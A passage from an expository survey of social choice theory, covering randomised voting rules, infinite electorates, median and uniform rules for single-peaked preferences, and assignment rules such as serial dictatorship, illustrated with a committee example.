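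- Supporting-size voting uses numbers bₙ ≥ bₙ₋₁ ≥ … ≥ b₀ ≥ 0 with bₖ + bₙ₋ₖ = 2/(m(m − 1)) for every k. For each rival, an alternative receives bₖ, where k is the number of voters who prefer it to that rival. Its probability is the sum.

Point voting amounts to drawing a voter at random and then drawing a place in that voter's ranking, with higher places at least as likely as lower ones. If a₁ = 1/n and the other weights are zero, the rule draws a single ballot and picks its top alternative. Supporting-size voting amounts to drawing a pair of alternatives and choosing between them with chances that depend on how many voters prefer each. If the alternative preferred by the majority always wins, the result is the randomised Copeland rule, named after a method that counts an alternative's majority wins over the others. The randomised Borda rule, under which an alternative's chance is proportional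 to the number of times voters rank it above another, is both a point-voting and a supporting-size rule.

Suppose Ada's ranking is harbour, park, station; Ben's is station, park, harbour; and Cleo's is park, harbour, station. Two members prefer the park to the harbour, and two prefer it to the station.

| Rule | Harbour | Park | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing one ballot | 33% | 33% | 33% |
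| Randomised Borda | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Randomised Copeland | 33% | 67% | 0% |

The two lower rules reflect the park's broad support, but they are inefficient. If all three members ranked harbour, park, station, both would still give the park a one-third chance.

An alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote is a Condorcet winner. Brandt and colleagues show that, with at least three voters and three alternatives, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m, where m is the number of alternatives. This limit is two thirds for three alternatives and one fifth for ten. It applies even to rules that are neither anonymous nor neutral. The randomised Copeland rule is the only anonymous and neutral strategy-proof rule that reaches it.

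At the other extreme, suppose there are three alternatives and a strategy-proof rule never gives an alternative more than a 10 per cent chance if everybody ranks it below another. The rule must then be equivalent to using a random dictatorship at least 70 per cent of the time. This result does not require anonymity either. Adding anonymity gives every voter an equal chance of being the dictator in the random dictatorship part, but does not change the limits on what a strategy-proof rule can achieve.

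### Infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite electorate. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, such as an endless succession of generations, some non-dictatorial rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Kirman and Sondermann explained in 1972 what these rules look like, using a notion from set theory. An ultrafilter on the set of voters is a collection of coalitions, here the winning ones, with four properties:

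- The empty coalition does not win.
- If a coalition wins, so does every larger coalition that contains it.
- If two coalitions win, the voters who belong to both also form a winning coalition.
- For every coalition, either it or the group of all other voters wins.

The rule ranks x above y whenever the voters who strictly prefer x to y form a winning coalition. It satisfies the weak Pareto principle and independence. Its strict preferences are transitive because, if one winning coalition prefers x to y and another prefers y to z, the voters in both coalitions prefer x to z. A similar argument covers ties.

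In a finite electorate such a rule is always a dictatorship. Take a smallest winning coalition W and a voter v in it. If v alone does not win, everybody except v does, and by the third property W without v also wins. This contradicts the choice of W as smallest, so v wins alone and W contains only v. By the same argument, an infinite electorate has a dictator if some finite coalition wins, so the non-dictatorial rules are those for which no finite coalition wins. Mihara (1997), in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, uses Zorn's lemma to prove that an ultrafilter of this kind exists, without supplying an example.

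These rules survive every relabelling that moves only finitely many voters. Let F be the set of voters who move. Since F is finite, it does not win, so the voters outside F form a winning coalition. Suppose the supporters of x over y win before the relabelling. By the third property, the supporters outside F also win. They keep their reports and so still support x afterwards, and by the second property the new set of supporters wins as well. The same argument in reverse shows that a losing set of supporters stays losing, so the order of x and y does not change.

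When there are infinitely many voters, the non-dictatorial rules that satisfy Arrow's other conditions are not anonymous under all relabellings. If the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such a rule follows either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered voters whenever each group is unanimous and the two disagree. Suppose it follows the odd-numbered voters. If they prefer the harbour to the park and the even-numbered voters prefer the park, the harbour ranks higher. If voters 1 and 2 then exchange reports, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on without end, the even-numbered voters support the harbour and the park ranks higher. Any finite number of these swaps leaves the ranking unchanged, but all of them together reverse it. Checking anonymity one swap at a time is therefore enough only for finite electorates.

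Non-dictatorship offers little protection when there are infinitely many voters. If the voters are numbered and divided into a thousand groups by the last three digits of their numbers, Arrow's other conditions imply that exactly one group is decisive, meaning that society adopts any strict preference its members share. Two groups with no members in common cannot both be decisive. If none of the thousand were, the voters outside each group would be decisive, and so would the voters common to all these sets, but no voter is outside all thousand groups. One voter in a thousand can therefore overrule all the rest, and with a million groups, one in a million can.

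Mihara remarks that relabelling finitely many voters never changes the outcome of a non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the weak Pareto principle and independence. This is true when nobody is indifferent, but it fails when voters can be. Suppose Ada decides between x and y whenever a winning coalition is indifferent between them. She is not a dictator, because winning coalitions with strict preferences overrule her. But if Ada prefers x, Ben prefers y and everyone else is indifferent, swapping Ada's and Ben's preferences reverses the social ranking of x and y.

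Mihara shows that a fully anonymous rule can satisfy the weak Pareto principle and independence exactly when no coalition whose preferences the rule must consider is the same size as the rest of the electorate. This condition would hold if all but finitely many voters always agreed on every comparison, and the rule could then follow them, but that would leave very little for it to resolve.

With infinitely many voters, full anonymity is also a doubtful ideal. Relabelling an endless numbered list of voters can turn any infinite group with infinitely many opponents into any other such group. An anonymous rule therefore cannot distinguish a proposal that only one voter in a thousand supports from one that only one in a thousand opposes. *May's Theorem with an Infinite Population* (Fey, 2002) considers three versions of anonymity when extending May's theorem to this case. It adopts one called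 bounded anonymity and measures most coalitions by their density, the share of the first N voters who belong to them as N grows. Swapping neighbouring odd- and even-numbered voters leaves every density unchanged. *Unanimity, anonymity, and infinite population* (Cato, 2017) finds that unanimity also has several versions, only some of which are compatible with a given version of anonymity.

### Choosing under uncertainty

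The committee can also avoid dictatorship when it chooses a plan for an uncertain future. Suppose it must decide now where to build the library if a grant arrives and where to build it if not. Each member has utilities for the sites and their own estimate of the chance of a grant, and compares plans by expected utility. The committee could let Ada choose the site for the case where the grant arrives and Ben choose the site for the case where it does not. Neither has a reason to lie, neither is a dictator, and any of the three sites can be chosen in either case. But the rule is not anonymous, since swapping Ada's and Ben's reports can swap the sites in the plan.

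Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, characterises the anonymous, strategy-proof rules for this problem. He also requires a rule to select any plan that every voter reports as their favourite among the plans it can select. Under these rules, the outcome in each state of the world is either fixed in advance or chosen from two outcomes fixed in advance. Every such rule breaks down into independent parts, each of which is constant or belongs to one of four basic types. Three of those types depend on the voters' beliefs about which state will occur.

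In a vote by quota between two plans, members' votes can depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. For example, one plan puts the library at the harbour if the grant arrives and at the park if it does not, while the other does the reverse. A member who prefers the harbour to the park votes for the plan that puts the library there in the case she thinks more likely, so two members with the same preferences over sites may vote differently. The rule is anonymous and strategy-proof, but it can never choose the station, however many members want it, because neither plan includes it.

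## Choosing a point on a line and dividing a fixed amount

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when preferences are single-peaked, as preferences over amounts often are. Suppose the committee must decide what fraction of the library's budget to spend on books, and Ada's peak, the fraction she likes best, is 0.2. On each side of 0.2, she likes a fraction less the further it is from 0.2. She could prefer 0.4 to 0.1 or 0.1 to 0.4, because they lie on opposite sides of her peak.

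With such preferences, many strategy-proof rules give everyone some influence. Requiring anonymity leaves a family of medians when the group chooses one point for everyone, and a single efficient rule when it divides a fixed amount among its members.

### One number for each set of agents

Moulin found a formula in 1980 for every strategy-proof way of choosing a point that depends only on the agents' peaks. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, fills in the details of the proof. For points between 0 and 1, with xᵢ as agent i's peak, the formula is

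f(x₁, …, xₙ) = the minimum, over all sets S of agents, of max{a_S, the peaks of the agents in S}.

The rule has one parameter a_S for each set S of agents, including the empty set, so there are 2ⁿ parameters for n agents. The parameter a_S is the outcome when everyone in S reports 0 and everyone else reports 1. Adding agents to a set never raises its parameter.

With two agents, a short argument shows why these extreme profiles determine the whole rule.

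1. Hold Ben's report fixed. The outcomes that Ada can bring about form an interval, and strategy-proofness gives her the point in it that is nearest to her peak. This is the median of her peak and the two ends of the interval.
2. The ends are the outcomes when she reports 0 and when she reports 1. So f(x₁, x₂) is the median of x₁, f(0, x₂) and f(1, x₂).
3. By the same reasoning for Ben, f(0, x₂) is the median of x₂, f(0, 0) and f(0, 1), and f(1, x₂) is the median of x₂, f(1, 0) and f(1, 1). Four numbers therefore determine every outcome.

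Efficiency requires that f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1, which leaves two parameters. Ada's is the outcome when she reports 0 and Ben reports 1, and Ben's is the outcome when he reports 0 and she reports 1.

| Parameters | Ada's peak 0.2, Ben's 0.8 | Ada's peak 0.8, Ben's 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for Ada, 0.5 for Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for Ada, 0.6 for Ben | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0 for Ada, 1 for Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 |

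In the second row, Ada's peak is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.8. The formula takes the minimum of 1 for the empty set, max{0.3, 0.2} = 0.3 for Ada alone, max{0.6, 0.8} = 0.8 for Ben alone, and 0.8 for the two together, so the outcome is 0.3. When they exchange peaks, the four numbers become 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, and the outcome is 0.6.

This rule chooses Ada's peak whenever it lies between 0.3 and 0.6, whatever Ben reports. When her peak is outside that range, Ben's report can affect the outcome. In the last row the range covers the whole line, so Ada is a dictator. When the parameters are equal, the range is a single point.

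The formula also describes a series of votes between two alternatives, each vote with its own committee. For any cut-off c, the outcome is at most c exactly when the set of agents with peaks at or below c has a parameter of at most c. If the parameter is 0.3 for Ada alone and 0.6 for Ben alone, Ada can keep the outcome at or below 0.4 by herself, but Ben cannot.

The formula does not cover some strategy-proof rules. If the committee decides by majority vote whether to spend all or none of the money on books, Ada's vote depends on how she compares 0 with 1, which her peak does not reveal. Weymark shows that a strategy-proof rule depends only on peaks exactly when its possible outcomes leave no gap. Efficient rules meet this condition, because any point can be everybody's favourite and an efficient rule must then choose it.

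### Medians with fixed points

Under anonymity, a set's parameter depends only on its size. If Ada and Ben report 0 and Cleo reports 1, the outcome must be the same as when Ada and Cleo report 0 and Ben reports 1. So n + 1 numbers b₀ ≥ b₁ ≥ … ≥ bₙ replace the 2ⁿ parameters, where bₖ is the outcome when k agents report 0 and the others report 1. By Moulin's theorem for anonymous rules, the outcome is the median of the n peaks and these n + 1 fixed points.

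To see why, suppose k agents have peaks at or below some cut-off c. By the formula, the outcome is at most c exactly when bₖ is at most c. If bₖ is at most c, so are bₖ₊₁, …, bₙ, which gives n − k + 1 fixed points at or below c. Together with the k peaks, they make up n + 1 of the 2n + 1 numbers, so the median is at most c. If bₖ is above c, at most n of the numbers are at or below c, so the median is above c.

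Economists often call the fixed points phantom voters. Efficiency places one at each end of the line, where they cancel out, and leaves n − 1 to choose. A committee of three has two. If its members' peaks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the choice matters a good deal:

| Fixed points | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 (always the lowest peak) |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 (always the median peak) |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3 |
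| 1 and 1 | 0.9 (always the highest peak) |

These rules all treat the three members alike, but the first and last strongly favour one end of the line. Anonymity requires equal treatment of the members but does not determine how much support it takes to move the outcome. It still reduces the number of free parameters in an efficient rule from six to two for three members, and from 1,022 to nine for ten members.

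Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) show in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that proportionality singles out the rule with evenly spaced fixed points among strategy-proof rules. Proportionality requires that when every agent reports 0 or 1, the outcome equals the fraction who report 1. An earlier theorem by Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Wortman Vaughan also assumed anonymity and continuity, but neither is necessary, because proportionality fixes the outcome at all 2ⁿ profiles of 0s and 1s, and these outcomes determine a strategy-proof rule.

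Anonymity is redundant in this theorem because proportionality already counts every agent equally. Shareholders might prefer the outcome to equal the fraction of shares held by those who report 1. That condition also singles out one strategy-proof rule, which is not anonymous if their holdings differ.

### Choosing an interval

The committee must also set the library's opening hours. Ada wants 9–17 and Ben wants 12–14. Yu (2026) extends single-peakedness to such choices in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*. An agent prefers interval A to a different interval B if A's start lies between B's start and the start of the agent's favourite interval, and A's end lies between B's end and the end of the favourite. So Ada prefers 10–16 to 11–15, but she may rank 9–14 and 12–17 either way.

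Yu shows that the strategy-proof rules that depend only on agents' favourite intervals again have one parameter for each set of agents, but each parameter is now an interval. Anonymity reduces these parameters to n + 1 fixed intervals. The rule then takes the median start and the median end of all the intervals, both the agents' and the fixed ones.

Requiring efficiency as well leaves far fewer rules than it does for single points. The only rule left when the number of agents is odd takes the ordinary median of the starts and the ordinary median of the ends, and no rule is left when the number is even.

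Suppose Ada wants the library open from 9 to 17 and Ben wants it open from 12 to 14. If they adopt the earlier of their two opening times and the earlier of their two closing times, it opens from 9 to 14. Both would prefer 12 to 17 if Ada cares more about late closing than early opening and Ben minds an early start more than a late finish. Taking the later of each time would produce 12 to 17, but with the opposite priorities both would prefer 9 to 14. Taking the earlier opening time and the later closing time can also give hours that both like less than an alternative. If Ada wants 9 to 10 and Ben wants 16 to 17, this rule opens the library from 9 to 17, and both may prefer 12 to 13.

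The ordinary median avoids this for three members. At most one of them wants a start later than the median start, and at most one wants an end later than the median end. At least one member therefore wants neither, and that member objects to any change that makes the start or the end later without making either earlier. The same argument shows that every other combination of changes also has an objector. With an even number of members there is no single middle report, so the argument fails.

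A committee of four can meet all the other requirements by counting the chair's interval twice. This gives five reports, so the same argument applies.

### Members who want the facility far away

Some people want to live near a new bus station, and others want it as far away as possible. The second group has single-dipped preferences, meaning that each member has a worst point and, on either side of it, prefers locations farther away. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Gallo, 2024) assumes that everybody knows which group each person belongs to, but not where their best or worst point lies.

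Full anonymity makes no sense here, because a person known to want the station nearby cannot exchange preferences with one known to want it far away. Gallo therefore requires type-anonymity, under which exchanges within each group never change the outcome. She shows that the strategy-proof rules of this kind work in two steps:

1. Take the median of the peaks of those who want the station nearby and a set of fixed values. Each fixed value is either a site or a pair of neighbouring sites.
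2. If the median is a single site, choose it. If it is a pair, everyone votes. The left-hand site wins if it has enough supporters in each group, and each group has its own quota.

Suppose the possible sites for a bus station along a road are the harbour, the park and the railway, in that order. Ada and Ben want the station nearby, while Cleo and Dan want it far away. The fixed values are the harbour, the pair of harbour and park, and the railway. If Ada's favourite is the harbour and Ben's is the railway, the median of their favourites and the fixed values is the pair, which leaves a choice between the harbour and the park. The harbour has a quota of one supporter in each group. Ada's support meets the first quota, so the harbour wins if either Cleo or Dan prefers it to the park.

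Cleo and Dan have equal influence, but only over choices between neighbouring sites. If the station could go anywhere along an unbroken stretch of road, no two sites would be neighbours, so the people who wanted it far away would have no influence. Type-anonymity permits this because it doesn't restrict how influence is divided between groups.

The assumption that types are public is essential. Gallo cites earlier proofs that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite conclusion holds again if each person may have any single-peaked or single-dipped preference.

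### The uniform rule

When the committee divides an amount, each member cares about their own share. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo must share one unit of paid work and their peaks are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The peaks add up to 1.2, so at least one of them must get less than their peak. Efficiency here means that nobody gets more than their peak when the peaks add up to more than the amount, and nobody gets less than their peak when the peaks add up to less.

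The uniform rule applies a common limit. If the peaks add up to more than the amount available, each member gets the smaller of their peak and a cap λ. If the peaks add up to less, each gets the larger of their peak and a floor μ. The cap or floor is whatever value makes the shares add up to the amount available. Here the cap is 0.35, and the shares are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. If the peaks were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the floor would be 0.25, and the shares would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

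Nobody can gain by lying. Ada wants more than 0.35, but reporting a higher peak leaves the cap unchanged, and reporting a lower one cannot increase her share. Cleo already has her ideal share.

The proportional rule, by contrast, gives Ben 0.4/1.2, or one third. If he claimed a peak of 8/15, the reported peaks would total 4/3, and he would receive the 0.4 he wants.

Sprumont (1991) proved in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* that the uniform rule is the only rule that is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof. He also showed that all three conditions are needed. Giving every member an equal share is anonymous and strategy-proof but inefficient, while the proportional rule is anonymous and efficient but not strategy-proof. Letting the members choose in a fixed order is efficient and strategy-proof but not anonymous.

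### Why only one rule remains

Many anonymous rules for choosing a common point are efficient and strategy-proof. The contrast with division is easiest to see with two agents, because dividing one unit between Ada and Ben means choosing Ada's share, which is a point on a line. Ben's ideal point is one minus his own peak. Moulin's formula therefore applies, and an efficient rule has two parameters, which are Ada's share when neither agent wants anything and her share when both want everything.

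In both situations the agents make identical reports, so anonymity requires equal shares, and both parameters must be one half. The uniform rule for two agents is thus the median of Ada's peak, Ben's ideal for her share, and one half. For a common point, anonymity requires only that the two parameters be equal.

With three agents, Sprumont's proof starts from the same fact about individual incentives, that each agent's share is the median of their peak and two limits that depend only on the other agents' reports. If somebody else wants the whole unit, the lower limit is zero, because efficiency then requires that an agent who wants nothing gets nothing. The upper limit caps the agent's share, and one can find it step by step.

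1. Suppose all three want the whole unit. They get 1/3 each, so an agent's cap is 1/3 when both of the others want everything.
2. Let Cleo's peak fall to 0.3. This is below her cap, so she gets 0.3, and Ada and Ben share the remaining 0.7 equally. An agent's cap is therefore 0.35 when the others report 1 and 0.3. If Cleo's peak fell to 0.4 instead, she would get 1/3, and the corresponding cap would be 1/3.
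3. Now let Ben's peak fall to 0.4 while Cleo's is 0.3 and Ada still wants everything. By step 2, Ben gets 0.35 and Cleo gets 0.3. Ada gets the remaining 0.35, which is her cap when the others report 0.4 and 0.3.
4. Ada's cap stays the same when her own peak falls to 0.5, so she gets 0.35. Starting instead with Ben or Cleo as the one who wants everything gives 0.35 for Ben and 0.3 for Cleo.

These steps use symmetry only where several agents want the whole unit and so have identical preferences. The theorem therefore does not require full anonymity. Ching (1994) proved in *An alternative characterization of the uniform rule* that equal treatment of equals is enough. Sprumont showed that envy-freeness is also enough, because it too forces agents with identical preferences to receive equal shares here.

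Equal treatment of equals is a much weaker condition in general. The earlier rule that gives Ada everything unless her report matches Ben's satisfies it but is not strategy-proof. If Ben wants the whole unit and Ada wants 0.9, he can get half by claiming to want 0.9 too. Strategy-proofness links each agent's shares across profiles, so equal treatment at profiles with matching reports extends to all the others.

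### Equal division as a fallback

Under the uniform rule, everybody does at least as well as with an equal share. In the example, an equal share is 1/3. Cleo wants less and gets her ideal, while Ada and Ben each get 0.35, which is closer to their peaks than 1/3. According to *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness in a private goods allotment* (Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa, 2025), Sprumont's conditions, and anonymity in particular, in effect entitle each agent to an equal share.

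Besides creating this entitlement, anonymity rules out giving some members priority over what others leave unclaimed. Suppose each member may claim 1/3, and whatever the others leave unclaimed goes to Ada until she reaches her peak, then to Ben, then to Cleo. With peaks of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, Cleo leaves 1/30 unclaimed, and Ada receives it. The shares are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. This rule is efficient and strategy-proof, and nobody does worse than with an equal share, but it favours Ada over Ben because of her name.

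*Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) characterises the uniform rule with a guarantee of equal division instead of anonymity, and weakens strategy-proofness to require only that a rule offer no obvious opportunities to manipulate. Consistency removes Ada's advantage. It requires that if some members leave with their shares, applying the rule again to the remaining members and amount must not change the remaining members' shares. Once Cleo has left with 0.3, Ada and Ben have 0.7 to divide, and an equal share is 0.35 each.

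### Sequential allotment rules

Groups often have reasons to treat members differently, such as a senior employee's right to a minimum number of hours or a partner's prior claim to part of a contract. Barberà, Jackson and Neme (1997), in *Strategy-Proof Allotment Rules*, drop anonymity and describe the rules that can respect such claims. They keep efficiency and strategy-proofness and add replacement monotonicity, which requires that if an agent's new report raises that agent's share, nobody else's share rises, and if it lowers that agent's share, nobody else's falls. The rules that meet these three conditions are the sequential allotment rules.

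Such a rule has two reference divisions, one for when the agents want too much in total and one for when they want too little. When they want too much, the rule works as follows.

1. Each agent has a guaranteed amount, and the guarantees add up to the total.
2. Anybody who wants no more than their guarantee takes their peak and leaves.
3. The rule distributes what they did not take among the remaining agents, so that no guarantee falls.
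4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until all the remaining agents want more than their guarantees. They then receive those guarantees.

When the agents together want less than the whole unit, the process runs in reverse. Anyone who wants at least their reference amount gets their peak, and the others' reference amounts fall. The family includes the uniform rule, which uses equal reference divisions and equal adjustments, and a priority order, which guarantees the whole unit to the first agent and nothing to the others.

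The next table compares four of these rules. In the second and third columns, Ada and Cleo have exchanged peaks.

| Rule | Ada 0.5, Ben 0.4, Cleo 0.3 | Ada 0.3, Ben 0.4, Cleo 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 |
| Guarantees of 1/3 each, with spare amounts going to Ada, then Ben, then Cleo | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 |
| Guarantees of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with equal division of spare amounts | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 |
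| Priority order: Ada, Ben, Cleo | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 |

The uniform rule is the only one under which Ada and Cleo exchange shares when they exchange peaks. With the third rule, a group can recognise seniority without going as far as a priority order. Cleo has the smallest guarantee, but she can always have a fifth of the unit.

When the two reference divisions differ, some agents can get any share within a certain range by asking for it, whatever the others report. Suppose Ada and Ben divide one unit, and Ada's reference amount is 0.6 when they want more than one unit in total and 0.3 when they want less. She can have any share between 0.3 and 0.6, whatever Ben reports. This is the same rule as the one with parameters 0.3 and 0.6 for choosing a common point. If the two reference divisions coincide, no agent has such a range, and everyone does at least as well as with their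 reference amount.

Replacement monotonicity is necessary for this description. Suppose Cleo always chooses first, followed by Ada if Cleo takes less than 0.2 and by Ben otherwise. The outcome is always efficient, and nobody gains by lying, since Cleo gets her ideal share whoever comes next. But this rule violates replacement monotonicity, because when Ada and Ben both want 0.6 and Cleo's share rises from 0.1 to 0.3, Ada's share falls from 0.6 to 0.1 while Ben's rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Anonymity makes the condition unnecessary, because the uniform rule is the only anonymous rule that is efficient and strategy-proof, and it satisfies replacement monotonicity.

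Unequal guarantees need not make a rule harder to understand. In *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof*, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023) study the division of whole units, such as shifts or shares in a company. For every sequential allotment rule, they construct a game in which agents act in turn and honesty is plainly the best choice, because the worst result it can lead to is at least as good as the best result a lie can lead to.

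When the two reference divisions coincide, the game starts from that division, and the agents say one by one whether they want more, less or exactly their current amount. Single units then move from agents who want less to agents who want more, until one of these groups is empty. Full anonymity is impossible here, because three shifts cannot be split equally between two people with the same preferences. A rule can at best keep the shares of such people within one unit of each other.

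### Joint limits and several goods

A group may face limits on how it can divide the amount. In one of Moulin's examples, four partners divide 100 shares, and no two of them may hold more than 66 between them. Their peaks are 10, 15, 35 and 40, which add up to 100, but the last two total 75, which is over the limit for a pair.

The uniform-gains rule starts from equal division, 25 each, and moves everybody towards their peak by equal amounts as far as the limits allow. Here it moves each partner by 8, giving 17, 17, 33 and 33. The first two get more than they want and the last two get less, but the division is efficient because lowering the first two shares would raise the last two above their joint limit.

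Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, asks whether the conditions of Sprumont's theorem still single out one rule when joint limits on the shares treat all agents alike. Strategy-proofness restricts only how an agent's report affects their own share, and under joint limits the report may also affect how the others divide the rest. Chen proves that uniform gains is still the only efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof rule for groups of two to six. The question is open for larger groups, but the result holds for any size if one also requires that two reports with the same peak always give an agent the same share.

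With several goods, the obvious extension is to apply the uniform rule to each good separately. This is strategy-proof but inefficient. If Ada and Ben each want more than half of both goods, each gets half of both, even if Ada cares mostly about one good and Ben about the other and both would gain from a trade.

*Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) therefore weakens efficiency to the requirement that no other strategy-proof rule is at least as good for everyone at every profile and better for someone at some profile. The good-by-good uniform rule is the only undominated strategy-proof rule that satisfies equal treatment and a version of replacement monotonicity for several goods. If equal treatment is dropped, a serial rule, which favours some agents over others, also qualifies.

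## Assigning indivisible objects without payments

The uniform rule can treat people with identical preferences alike because hours of work are divisible, but offices are indivisible. Suppose Ada and Ben must share out offices a and b without payments, and both prefer a. As with the government's only licence, anonymity would require two people with identical reports to receive the same thing, so no deterministic rule that hands out both offices can be anonymous. A rule can be anonymous if it may leave offices empty. For example, it could give an office only to a person who is alone in ranking it first, but then neither Ada nor Ben would get an office.

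One could still require anonymity when the people who exchange reports have different preferences. Kondo and Serizawa (2015), in *Notions of anonymity for object assignment*, show that a rule for two people can meet this requirement. Suppose Ada owns a and Ben owns b, and they trade if both gain. This rule is efficient and strategy-proof. If both want a, Ada keeps it, and if both want b, Ben keeps it.

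With three people and three offices, no deterministic rule is anonymous, even if it is allowed to be inefficient or manipulable. Suppose Ada and Ben submit the same ranking, Cleo submits a different one, and the rule gives office a to Ada, b to Ben and c to Cleo.

1. Ben and Cleo exchange reports. Ben now gets c and Cleo gets b, which leaves a for Ada.
2. Ada and Ben, whose reports now differ, exchange them. Ada gets c and Ben gets a.
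3. Ada and Cleo exchange reports. Ada gets b and Cleo gets c.

Cleo has her original report back, and Ada and Ben both report the ranking they shared at the start. The profile is therefore the original one, yet Ada and Ben have changed places.

### Choosing in a fixed order

Since a deterministic rule cannot give the agents equal roles, the theorems describe rules with unequal ones. The simplest is serial dictatorship, under which agents choose in a fixed order, each taking its favourite remaining office. Svensson characterised it in 1999. According to *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Brandt, Greger and Romen, 2023), his theorem is that every deterministic rule that is strategy-proof, neutral and non-bossy is a serial dictatorship. A rule is non-bossy if no agent can change what another receives without changing what it receives itself.

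The proof is short when there are as many offices as agents.

1. Suppose Ada gets x and then changes her report without moving any office from below x to above it. She still gets x. If she got something she now ranks above x, she already ranked it above x before, so the new report would have been a profitable lie. If she got something she now ranks below x, returning to the old report would be one. By non-bossiness, nobody else's office changes either.
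2. When all three members submit the same ranking, somebody gets the top office, somebody the middle one and somebody the last. Say these are Ada, Ben and Cleo. By neutrality, the same holds for every ranking they might share.
3. Take any profile. Let x be Ada's favourite, y Ben's favourite among the other two, and z the office that remains. If all three ranked x, y, z, they would get x, y and z by step 2. Now replace these reports with the real ones. Ada ranks nothing above x, Ben ranks at most x above y, and Cleo can rank only x and y above z. By step 1 the assignment stays the same, and it is what they would get by choosing in turn.

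*Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) reaches the same rules without neutrality or non-bossiness. It requires a fixed order to settle every clash between agents with identical reports, so that the earlier agent gets the better office. It also requires strategy-proofness and that nobody prefers an empty office to their own. Suppose Ada is first in the order but Ben gets her favourite office. If he copied her report, strategy-proofness would let him keep that office, but the fixed order gives Ada the better office when their reports are identical. So Ada always gets her favourite, and the same argument applies to the next agent in the order. Strategy-proofness thus extends priority from identical reports to all profiles, as it extended equal treatment in the division of hours.

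### Owners, heirs and brokers

If efficiency replaces neutrality, the agents may have claims on particular offices. The basic procedure is David Gale's top trading cycles, in which each agent starts with one office. Each agent points to the owner of the office they like best, who may be themselves. At least one cycle always forms, and each agent in a cycle takes the office they like best and leaves. The others repeat the procedure with the remaining offices.

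Pápai's hierarchical exchange rules of 2000 let one agent own several objects. When that agent leaves with one, the others pass to heirs whom the rule names in advance. Serial dictatorship is the extreme case in which one agent owns everything and the next inherits all that is left. Pycia and Ünver added brokers in 2017. In *Random Serial Dictatorship* (2018), Bade adds braids and proves that ownership, brokers and braids account for every deterministic rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy.

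| Role | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Owner | Take any office they own, or trade it for one they prefer |
| Heir | Nothing at first, then the same as an owner once offices pass to them |
| Broker | Trade one particular office for an owner's, but not take it while at least two owners remain |
| Member of a braid | Report a ranking of the last three offices; the rule avoids giving each of the three members one particular office, as far as efficiency allows |

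Suppose Ada owns office a, Ben owns office b and Cleo is the broker of office c. All three like c best, and Cleo likes a second best. Cleo cannot keep c, as an owner could, but she can choose whose office to trade it for. She takes Ada's, so Ada gets c and Ben keeps b. A broker has more power than an owner over who else gets her office.

According to Brandt and colleagues, nobody has yet described all the efficient and strategy-proof deterministic rules, which also include bossy ones.

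### Assigning the roles by lot

Random serial dictatorship chooses the order in which agents pick uniformly at random. Each agent receives a probability of getting each office, and agents who swap reports also swap these probabilities, so the rule is anonymous. It is strategy-proof because no agent can gain by lying under any order. It is also ex post efficient, since every assignment it can produce is efficient. Manea (2009) notes that New York City has used it in the third round of its school placement.

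Another lottery first gives each person an office at random, then lets the owners trade in cycles. Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez (1998), in *Random Serial Dictatorship and the Core from Random Endowments*, proved that the two lotteries are the same, and Donald Knuth found the result independently. The next table shows that they agree when Ada and Ben rank the offices a, b, c and Cleo ranks them b, a, c. Each list of offices is in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo.

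| Final offices | Orders of choice that lead there | Initial offices that lead there |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Ada–Ben–Cleo | a, b, c |
| b, a, c | Ben–Ada–Cleo | b, a, c |
| a, c, b | Ada–Cleo–Ben, Cleo–Ada–Ben | a, c, b and b, c, a |
| c, a, b | Ben–Cleo–Ada, Cleo–Ben–Ada | c, a, b and c, b, a |

In the third row, for example, Ada may start with b and Cleo with a. Each prefers the other's office, so they trade.

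Bade's theorem generalises this to every efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy rule, whatever owners, heirs, brokers and braids it has. If a lottery decides who fills which role, the resulting probabilities are those of random serial dictatorship.

Her proof turns one rule into another by small steps. It starts with the rule under which each role owns one office. Under the next rule, the first role owns two offices and the second role inherits whichever of them is left. For any fixed reports and assignment of people to roles, either both rules give the same result, or the new rule gives the old rule's result once the people in the first two roles trade places. Every result therefore comes from equally many role assignments under the two rules. Further steps concentrate ownership until one role owns everything, and eventually the rule becomes a serial dictatorship. Brokers and braids need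 slightly different steps, but none of these steps changes the roles of more than three people.

If a department decides which role inherits from which and then fills the roles by lot, its decision doesn't affect anyone's chances unless the rule is bossy. With a nonbossy rule, the structure of claims matters only when particular people hold them.

### Equal treatment, efficiency and honesty

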